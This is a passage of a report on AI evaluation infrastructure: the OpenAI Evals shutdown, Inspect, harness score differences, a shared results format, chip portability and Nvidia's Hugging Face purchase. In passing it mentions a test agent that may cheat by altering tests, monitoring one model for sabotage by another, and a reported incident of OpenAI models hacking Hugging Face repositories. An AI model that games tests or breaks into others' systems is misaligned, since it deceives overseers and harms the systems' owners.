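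## Shared evaluation software and result formats

Researchers can also lose a test when the software that runs it is discontinued. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, a service customers used to store and run tests of language models and keep the results. It planned to make existing tests read-only on 31 October and to shut the service down on 30 November.

The shutdown of OpenAI Evals probably went ahead. On 1 December, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described it as scheduled, but *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* (TecnoAndroid) reports that Agent Builder, another OpenAI tool with the same closing date, has been off since 30 November.

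OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains that customers could use Evals to test other companies' models as well as OpenAI's. A team could therefore depend on OpenAI for its tests even if it had never studied an OpenAI model.

### Moving tests out of OpenAI's Evals

A test on Evals consisted of a description of the data's structure, a file of questions the team uploaded, and graders, which were the rules for marking answers. OpenAI kept these on its servers with a record of each run. Most teams presumably still had their question files, but they also needed the graders and the old results.

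OpenAI recommended that customers move to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that keeps each test in a text file on the user's computer. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user cboisen could not find the button that was supposed to export a test in a form Promptfoo could run. The only export available seemed to be a file of results. Someone replied that such a file is useful for comparing old runs but lacks the information needed to repeat them, and that OpenAI supported the runnable export only for some types of test. By late October, OpenAI's migration guide (2026) covered only rebuilding a test by hand.

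A rebuilt test may not give the same scores. The guide warns that text-similarity graders can produce different numbers in Promptfoo, and advises users to check any rebuilt judge model before relying on it. A team with a long series of safety scores had to run at least one old model in both systems to learn whether the series could continue, and had to do so before Evals became read-only and while the old model was still in service. OpenAI also scheduled its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November, so teams that kept their questions there had to copy them out first.

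Gonzales warns that a company's automated checks may keep reporting success after the test they rely on has stopped running, much as some software hid the errors from retired models.

Promptfoo removes most of the dependence on a hosted service, but it keeps customers with OpenAI. In March 2026, three months before announcing the end of Evals, OpenAI (2026) said that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies' AI agents. The deal was not yet final. Promptfoo promises to maintain the open-source version and to keep supporting many providers' models. If it stopped, users could continue from the existing code, but they would have to keep up with every provider's API changes themselves. Owning Promptfoo would also give OpenAI an interest in how the tool compares OpenAI's models with competitors' models.

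### The parts of an Inspect evaluation

Inspect is the open-source framework of the UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a widely used evaluation framework, along with EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and Stanford University's HELM.

Inspect splits a test into parts that a team can replace separately. The table uses the earlier example of the programming agent that may cheat.

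| Part | What it does in this example | Does it depend on the model's provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the buggy programs, the instructions and the failing tests | No |
| Solver | Sets the procedure, such as how the agent loops through its steps and when it must stop | Only if it uses one provider's special features |
| Tools | Let the agent read, edit and run files | Not if Inspect runs them, but a provider's own web search does not carry over |
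| Sandbox | Runs the agent's commands in an isolated environment, usually a Docker container | No |
| Scorer | Checks whether the program works and whether the agent altered the test | No for a fixed rule, yes for a closed judge model |
| Model adapter | Translates between Inspect and the provider's API | Yes |
| Log | Records the settings, messages, tool calls and scores | Its structure does not, but encrypted reasoning stays unreadable |

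To run the test on another model, a team mostly has to change the model's name in a command. The new model can be served through another company's API or run on the team's own hardware. The difficulties with retained reasoning and compaction remain, because they arise in the adapter and the solver.

The adapter needs the most upkeep because providers change their APIs. When OpenAI stopped accepting tool calls for its newest models through its older request format, every harness that relied on that format needed new code. If teams share software, one programmer can make the fix for everyone, whereas teams that write their own harnesses must each notice the API change and repair their own code.

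Keeping the scorer separate from the run also saves money, because Inspect can apply a new scorer to an existing log without calling the tested model again. Suppose a team has logs of 2,000 agent runs that cost $5 each, and the provider retires the judge model. The team has to pay for a new judge to read the logs, but it doesn't have to spend another $10,000 on the runs. It can rescore the logs even if the tested model has been retired too, unless the new scorer needs something missing from the log, such as an unsaved file the agent created in the sandbox.

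EleutherAI's harness defines each benchmark in a short configuration file. For many multiple-choice tests, it gets the model's probability for each possible answer and picks the highest, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This is fast and avoids having to interpret a rambling reply, but it requires probabilities for text that the harness supplies, which most closed models' APIs do not return. A team can switch to a version in which the model writes its answer, but the two versions may give different scores. The harness is therefore easiest to use with open-weight models, while researchers who test agents are usually better off with Inspect.

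### METR's change of software

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, is an example of what an evaluator has to sort out when it changes software. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR used to run its tests on Vivaria, a platform it built itself. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update to these measurements, it moved to Inspect and also changed the set of tasks.

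When the tasks and software change at once, readers cannot tell from the old and new results how much the software mattered. In an invented example, a model has a time horizon of 100 minutes with the old tasks and software and 120 minutes with the new ones. The evaluator then runs the old tasks in the new software and gets 90 minutes. The new software has lowered the result by 10 minutes, and the new tasks have raised it by 30. Without that extra run, readers might think the software had made no difference or had helped.

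The evaluator should repeat the extra run on several models, because the same software can improve one model's results and worsen another's. Batzner and colleagues compared two agent programs, Anthropic's Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Code cost less than CORE-Agent with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. If new software favours recent models, an evaluator that changes software partway through a series will overestimate the rate of progress. It therefore needs to rerun the older models, which it can do only while their providers still offer them.

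### One benchmark, several scores

Two teams can test the same model on the same questions and report very different scores. In 2023, people noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in HELM but 48.8% in EleutherAI's harness. According to Batzner and colleagues, the difference came from the harnesses. The gap of about 15 points was large enough to change which of two models looked better.

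The harnesses used different rules for what counts as a model's answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A, and the model gives these probabilities for its next token: 0.30 for "A", 0.25 for "B", 0.06 for "C", 0.04 for "D" and 0.35 for "The".

- MMLU's original code compared only the four letters. "A" is the most likely of them, so the model is right.
- HELM took whatever token the model was most likely to write. That is "The", so the model is wrong.
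- EleutherAI's harness compared whole answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. If the model would follow "A" with the right text half the time, that answer has a probability of 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. If it would follow "B" with its text 80% of the time, that answer has a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The harness picks B, so the model is wrong.

The three methods measure different things, and none results from a programming error. The first shows whether the model prefers the right letter, and the second also tests whether it answers in the required form. The third can penalise a correct answer for unusual wording. EleutherAI's harness now compares the four letters, as the original code did, and gives its tasks version numbers so that users can see when a definition has changed.

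Sharing the code does not remove every difference either. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each question's new score with the one HELM had published. On a product-matching benchmark, they could not compare any scores because the same HELM recipe had selected different questions after other data-preparation software changed the order of the rows. On a reasoning benchmark, the published answers from the open model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored a little above zero. The blanks apparently came from how the model was served. On a third benchmark, about 8% of the scores differed, which ordinary randomness in the answers could explain.

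Anyone who relied on the published summary for Pythia would have concluded that the model could not do the task at all. HELM had released the individual outputs, so Batzner and colleagues could see that Pythia had given blank answers. In a safety test, blank answers would probably have made the model look harmless.

Evaluation tools sometimes use the same name for different measures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Some programs average the model's total error over tokens, and others average the same total over words. Batzner and colleagues report per-token perplexities of 10.86 for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 5.47 for Llama-2-7B, so Llama's is about half of OPT's. The per-word figures are 12.29 and 8.79, which makes Llama's only 28% lower. Comparing one model's per-token figure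 with the other's per-word figure would be meaningless.

### A common format for results

*Every Eval Ever* is a published format for test results and a public collection of them on Hugging Face, meant to keep such details attached to the scores. The project belongs to EvalEval, a research coalition that Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the University of Edinburgh host. About 40 researchers gave structured comments on the design and about 110 more commented informally.

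Each record covers one run. It gives the source of the result and whether the model's developer, an independent group or the contributor ran the test. It also names the model and says whether the evaluator used it through a company's API or ran it on local machines with particular software. The record includes settings such as temperature, along with the scores. For each score, it gives the possible range and whether higher or lower is better, because 0.31 would be a good result on a test of toxic language but a poor one on a programming test. An optional second file holds every prompt, answer and tool call.

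If a setting is unknown, its field stays blank instead of being filled with a default. The collection also keeps conflicting results, so both of LLaMA's MMLU scores are valid records, and the difference between the harnesses appears alongside them. Maintainers publish corrections separately rather than overwriting accepted records.

Batzner and colleagues provide converters for logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness, so teams do not have to retype their results. An automatic check rejects records that break the format's rules. By 4 May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 summary results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which had arrived in 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating these runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agent tests.

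Those totals are a poor measure of how many organisations have adopted the format, because contributors copied many of the results from papers and public leaderboards. There are a few signs of adoption. EvalEval uses the collection to supply Evaluation Cards, its own service for summarising test results. Drupal, which makes open-source website software, has a proposal to adopt the format for its AI tests and structure those tests to match Inspect's datasets and scorers. It would matter more for safety research if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their own safety results in this format.

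Converting old results also cannot restore details that nobody recorded. The table shows how often the collected results included some of the fields, with all 31 formats weighted equally.

| Field | Share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
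| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the answer | 23% |

The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of individual results. This figure is much worse than the table suggests because the largest sources are among those that omit the service. The gap is serious for anyone using the collection to compare hosted models, since Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that hosts of the same Llama model often gave different answers. Evaluators could fill it most easily by having their harness record the service and settings during the run.

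Another project, OpenEval, has its own format, built around individual test questions. Having two formats is a small problem if both record the same facts, because a converter can translate between them. Splitting the results between two incomplete collections would be a larger problem.

### Shared bugs and slow formats

When many evaluators use the same code, they also share its bugs. Suppose five groups each write their own scorer, and each scorer independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious bug. The chance that at least one group publishes a wrong result is 41%, but the chance that all five do is only 1 in 100,000. If they instead share one scorer with the same 10% chance of a bug, the chance that at least one group is wrong falls to 10%, but the chance that all five are wrong rises to 10%.

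The average number of wrong results is the same in both cases, but five separate scorers would probably disagree, and the disagreement would lead someone to the bug. With a shared scorer, all five groups would agree and feel reassured. In practice, shared code probably has fewer bugs because more people read and use it, so it is the better choice for most tests. For a result that will decide whether a company releases a dangerous model, it would be worth having a second group write its own scorer and apply it to a sample of the same logs.

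A common format is also slow to cover new kinds of test. *Every Eval Ever* works best for text-based tests of a single model and only partly supports images, human preference ratings and tests with several agents. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, a reviewer asked how to record a system that passes work between models and was told that support would come when the format became more modular. Safety researchers already run tests that involve several models. For example, one model may do a task while a second watches it for sabotage, and the result depends on both.

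The format has a place for extra details, so the team could record the second model there. But if each team describes it differently, software cannot compare their results. Adding official fields too early is also risky, because researchers may not yet know which details matter. The maintainers have made a sensible compromise by letting new versions add fields without changing old records.

Inspect's users depend heavily on the UK AI Security Institute. Outsiders contribute code, but the institute decides what goes into the main version and controls the log format, which is a de facto standard. If the institute lost its funding or turned to other work, others could legally continue from a copy of the code. But they would have to maintain adapters for many model providers, and competing copies might start producing incompatible logs.

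Leaving Inspect would still be much easier than leaving Evals was, because users have the whole program and their own logs. A team can make the switch easier by keeping its questions, sandbox files and scoring rules in ordinary files that do not refer to Inspect. It would then have to rewrite only the code that connects them.

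## Who owns and pays for shared research infrastructure

A few programmers could maintain Inspect without the UK AI Security Institute, but other parts of the infrastructure would cost far more to replace. Chips are the most expensive part, and Nvidia, which designs most of them, has agreed to buy the site from which most researchers download models.

### From PyTorch to the chip

A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying large arrays of numbers. When a researcher's program uses PyTorch to multiply arrays on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch checks which device holds the arrays and what type of number they contain. It then calls cuBLAS, the CUDA library for this arithmetic. cuBLAS picks a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, to suit the size of the arrays and the model of the chip. Nvidia's driver starts the kernel on thousands of parallel threads, and the result stays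 in the chip's memory for the next operation. PyTorch is open source, but Nvidia does not publish the source code of cuBLAS.

AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm, most of which is open source. The ROCm version of PyTorch sends matrix multiplication to AMD's libraries instead of cuBLAS. It keeps "cuda" as the device name, so an ordinary script can run on an AMD chip without edits. For kernels written directly in CUDA, AMD offers a very similar language called HIP and a tool that translates much of the code automatically.

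Triton, an open-source language that OpenAI released, lets a programmer write a kernel once in a form of Python and compile it for Nvidia or AMD chips. PyTorch can generate Triton kernels automatically, so many people use Triton without knowing it. XLA, a compiler that began at Google, can compile a whole sequence of operations at once for Google's TPU chips or for graphics processors.

Standard operations are therefore fairly easy to move, but custom code is harder. Some popular libraries contain kernels tuned for Nvidia chips, for example to compress weights or speed up attention. A translated kernel may give correct results but run slowly, because AMD's chips group their threads differently and have different amounts of fast memory. If a library has no AMD version at all, the project has to wait until someone writes one.

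Some interpretability research avoids this problem because it needs the full table of how much weight the model gives to each earlier word. Fast attention kernels save time by never writing out that table, so researchers who want to read it have to use the slower version, which consists of standard PyTorch operations and is easier to move. Teams that train models or run agents at high speed depend much more on tuned kernels.

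Even a correct port can change the results, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Chips usually add in a more precise format, so real errors are far smaller, but Nvidia's and AMD's libraries may still add in different orders.

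An error this small matters only when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose that changing chips alters one token in 10,000. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays the same is

0.9999ⁿ

so about 5% of 500-token answers would change, and over 99% of agent runs of 50,000 tokens would. Most of the changed answers would probably differ only in wording, and a model's average refusal rate should hardly move. But the team could no longer reproduce a particular run exactly. Before changing chips in the middle of a project, it should run a sample of its tests on both, and check whether the results differ more than two runs on the same chip do.

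Support is another reason to stay with Nvidia. CUDA has long worked on Nvidia's gaming cards, so a student can write code on a desktop and run it later on a university cluster. For most of its history, ROCm officially supported only a few of AMD's consumer cards. Fewer researchers have used it, so fewer colleagues can help when something fails.

A small group often has little reason to switch vendors. Suppose, with hypothetical prices, that an Nvidia processor rents for $3 an hour and an AMD one for $2, and that the group's code runs at 80% of its usual speed on AMD. A project that needs 10,000 hours on Nvidia would cost $30,000. On AMD it would take 12,500 hours and cost $25,000. The $5,000 saved would pay for perhaps two weeks of a programmer's time, and getting one difficult library to work on AMD could take that long.

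A company with a thousand times the computing bill would save $5 million for about the same porting work. Large buyers are leading the move away from Nvidia. According to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Tesla may become its competitors in chips. Small research groups can benefit later from any software these companies publish.

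Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, notes that France's competition authority expressed concern in 2024 about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. American officials were reportedly worried about Nvidia's sales practices, including whether it penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips, a practice that better software for AMD's chips would not prevent.

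### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the hub to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

A year earlier, Hugging Face had refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026). The deal would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, and the founders reportedly wanted to keep the platform independent. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, did not confirm the offer and said that reports about the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality". If the report is accurate, the founders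 rejected a minority investment and later agreed to sell Nvidia the whole company. Delangue says they became convinced over the summer that Nvidia was the right home for it.

Money may have been part of the reason. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026), the analyst Zeus Kerravala cites an estimate that Hugging Face's revenue had reached about $150 million a year. He thinks this was too little for a company that stores and serves most of the world's open models and scans them for security problems.

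Nvidia is paying about 86 times that revenue, so it presumably expects to profit in other ways. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted by Axios, estimates that seven companies account for about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. If open models make AI cheaper, more companies will run their own models and Nvidia will have more customers for its chips. Another analyst points out in Deutscher's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia will also learn which models and datasets people download.

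Safety researchers should benefit from the first of these motives, because it gives Nvidia a reason to keep open models plentiful and easy to get. The second calls for some caution, because Hugging Face sells private storage, and an evaluator who stores unpublished test questions there entrusts them to a company that trains its own language models. Nothing suggests that Nvidia would look at them, but questions that must stay secret are safer on the evaluator's own machines.

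### What Nvidia promised

Huang promises that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder, continue to support many clouds and kinds of chip, and not require developers to use Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy models through it. Nvidia also made most of these commitments in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026). The filing does not include the promise that developers won't need Nvidia's chips. Huang's announcement sets no end date for the commitments and no penalty for breaking them.

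Nvidia could keep all of these promises and still favour its own products. The announcement does not cover the order in which the site lists models, and Nvidia is already the site's largest contributor, with more than 500 models. It also does not cover defaults, such as which hosting service the site suggests first to someone who wants to run a model, or how soon a new model must work on other companies' chips. If `transformers` supported each new model on Nvidia's chips immediately and on AMD's three months later, Hugging Face would still be supporting both.

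Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini that `transformers` is the "gatekeeper for model releases". He thinks it already leans towards Nvidia, but only because most of its users have Nvidia chips. Under Nvidia's ownership, the people who run it would have a financial reason to favour those chips.

Kerravala is less worried, because Nvidia doesn't need any one model to succeed as long as people train and run a lot of them. That is a good argument about models in general, but Nvidia has also been investing in particular model makers. It agreed a $6 billion deal with the start-up Poolside in August, as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* notes, and has held talks about buying or investing further in another, Reflection AI. The argument also barely covers chips, where Nvidia gains if open models run badly on AMD's.

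Deutscher reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face's last funding round. They will receive part of the purchase price but lose whatever influence their shares gave them.

Kerravala suggests watching whether other chipmakers keep equal footing in the site's documentation and integrations. Outsiders could also measure delays. For each new model, they could record how many days pass between its working on Nvidia's chips and its working on AMD's. A longer delay after the sale might be AMD's own fault, so they should make the same measurement for vLLM, the serving program mentioned earlier, which Hugging Face does not run. Then

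delay due to the new owner = increase in `transformers` − increase in vLLM

Suppose the median delay rises from 10 to 60 days in `transformers` and from 15 to 25 days in vLLM. The increase is 40 days larger in `transformers`, and AMD's general difficulties don't explain that difference. The 40-day figure may be an underestimate, because vLLM uses parts of `transformers` and some of the delay could spread to it. The measurements need to start before the sale closes to provide a baseline.

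### What a fork can copy

Delangue answered such worries by saying, "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it," meaning that anyone can copy the code and develop the copy separately. Kerravala considers the threat of forking a stronger safeguard than any promise, since Nvidia paid for users' trust and would lose it by favouring its own chips.

The threat is credible for `transformers` because AMD, Google and Amazon could each afford a team to maintain a copy that properly supports their chips. They would profit from doing so, as Telex and Memorex profited from making equipment that worked with IBM's computers.

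A working copy of the hub would need its models as well as its code. If the average model takes 10 gigabytes, the 3 million models on the site take 30 petabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost $600,000 a month, excluding the cost of downloads. Some uploaders also require users to accept terms before downloading, so whoever ran the copy might need those uploaders' permission.

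Another obstacle is that `transformers` downloads files from Hugging Face's site by default when a script gives only a model's name. A user can change the address with a single setting, but the new site has to offer the same files under the same names or old experiments will fail. Developers will also keep uploading new models where most people look. A rival hub would therefore start with old models and few visitors, and the lack of new models would make it harder to attract more visitors.

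A smaller copy would still be worth having. About 5,000 models would probably cover most of those that safety researchers have used in published work. At 20 gigabytes each, they would take up 100 terabytes and cost $2,000 a month to store at the same price. A few universities could share that cost and keep old experiments repeatable whatever happened to the hub.

### The Justice Department's questions

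The sale may still face antitrust objections. On 28 October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking how it would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's version of the story, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They also asked whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to harm its rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department routinely asks questions about large mergers, and this inquiry may lead to nothing.

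They came alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. That investigation covers Nvidia's purchase in December 2025 of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Many universities use the software to allocate time on their clusters. If the Hugging Face sale goes through, a researcher at one of these universities could be using Nvidia's products to reserve a machine, download a model, load it and run it. Nvidia has promised to keep SchedMD's software open as well.

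Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 11 November. Delangue said Hugging Face would keep working for open-source AI whoever led Nvidia, but for a time outsiders could not tell whether a successor would share Huang's enthusiasm for open models. The board reinstated him on 23 November, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

At that point the sale had not closed. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, and until then Hugging Face remains a separate company. The best outcome for researchers might be approval with conditions. If the department required equal treatment in ranking, defaults and hardware support, and appointed someone to check compliance, Hugging Face would get Nvidia's money and its users would not have to rely on Nvidia's promises alone.

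### Companies, foundations, governments and volunteers

Other owners have different weaknesses.

| Owner | Example | Who pays | Who decides | If the payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Hugging Face's hub | Investors and business customers, and Nvidia after the sale | The company's owners | Files go offline unless someone else pays to host them |
| Foundation | safetensors | Member companies support the foundation, and employers pay the programmers | Maintainers, under the foundation's rules | The name and code stay with the foundation, but work may slow down |
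| Public body | Inspect and the National Deep Inference Fabric | Taxpayers | The institute or the holders of the grant, within limits that the funder sets | The code remains, but any hosted service stops |
| Volunteers | Many small research libraries | Contributors, with their own time | Whoever maintains the project | The code remains, but nobody may be left to repair it |

Hugging Face gave safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, about five months before it agreed to the sale, so Nvidia will not acquire the format's name or repository. But Nvidia will employ the two Hugging Face programmers who lead the work. If Nvidia moved them to other projects, users would lose little for some time, because the format is simple and seldom needs to change.

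The same arrangement would protect `transformers` less well. That library needs new code for every new kind of model, so whoever pays its programmers has a lot of influence over it, even if a foundation owns the name. Foundations also get much of their money from large technology companies. Nvidia is a member of the PyTorch Foundation, but so are AMD and Google, which makes it hard for any one company to take control.

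Public money is most useful for services that researchers need and companies have little reason to offer. The National Deep Inference Fabric, for example, lets outside users read a model's activations free of charge, and few companies would earn much by offering this. But keeping one large model loaded on eight processors, at $3 an hour each, costs about $210,000 a year even if nobody uses it, and a funder may not renew a grant. If the grant ended, users would still have NNsight's code and their saved experiments, which they could run on rented machines at their own expense.

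Volunteers can maintain a file converter or a small library for years at almost no cost, but they are a poor choice for anything that must stay online around the clock. A foundation is well suited to maintaining a finished format, and a company or government to running a service with large monthly bills. Researchers who depend on such a service most need to know how long its funding will last, but few projects publish this.

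### Shared points of failure

When everyone uses the same site or library, a single break-in can affect them all. Forlini recalls that OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face's repositories in the summer of 2026. An intruder who replaced a popular model with an altered one could spoil many experiments at once. The safetensors format would stop the altered file from running hidden code, but the altered weights would still load without warning.

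A researcher can use a checksum to detect a replaced file only if the checksum came from somewhere other than the hub, such as the original team's paper. An intruder who can replace a file on the hub may also be able to replace the checksum beside it, but can't change the one printed in the paper.

A gateway program such as LiteLLM holds a team's access keys for every provider the team uses. A malicious version could steal all of them, letting an attacker run up bills or read stored conversations at several companies. Teams that install each new release automatically would be the first to run it. They can protect themselves by pinning the version they use, waiting some days before upgrading, and giving each project its own keys with a spending limit.

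Fortune (2026) reported that the payments company Stripe had bought OpenRouter, a hosted gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, for more than $7 billion. Users of a hosted gateway have less protection from a new owner than users of LiteLLM, who can run its code on their own machines.

### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, adopted in 2023 and applied since 12 September 2025, is meant to reduce lock-in to cloud providers. A customer who wants to switch has to give the provider at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help move the customer's data and applications, but can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge the customer for its own costs in making the move. After that date, it may not charge for switching at all, including for transferring the data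 out.

That fee can matter to interpretability researchers, because activations take up a lot of space. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, saving them all takes about 262 kilobytes per token, or 26 terabytes for 100 million tokens. At 9 cents per gigabyte, moving them to another cloud provider would cost about $2,400. Under the ban on charges, a European team that switched providers would not pay this, but it would still have to rewrite its code.

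It is less clear whether the rules cover model APIs. The Act covers services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. Renting processors clearly qualifies. A model API probably does too, because it runs on such a pool and the Act covers software services as well as raw computing. But a provider could argue that its customers are buying answers and have no control over the computers that produce them.

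Even if the rules apply, they cannot make a closed model portable. Customers can take the data they put in and the data their use of the service produced, but not the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. A team could therefore demand its prompts, answers, test logs and training examples, but not GPT-4o's weights. The same is true of a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned, because it consists mostly of OpenAI's weights, and even a small set of added weights would be useless without them.

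Encrypted reasoning is a harder case. The customer's own requests produced it, which is an argument for including it, but OpenAI and Anthropic encrypt it because they regard it as valuable to competitors, and they would very likely call it a trade secret.

The Act also requires providers of basic infrastructure, such as processors and storage, to help a customer reach "functional equivalence", meaning roughly the same results from the new service as from the old. Providers of other services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. This would make it easier to send the same prompts to Claude, but Claude might still answer differently from GPT-4o.

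All these rules help customers who want to leave a provider. The rules on switching do not require a provider to keep running a model it is about to retire, even if a safety researcher wants to keep using it.
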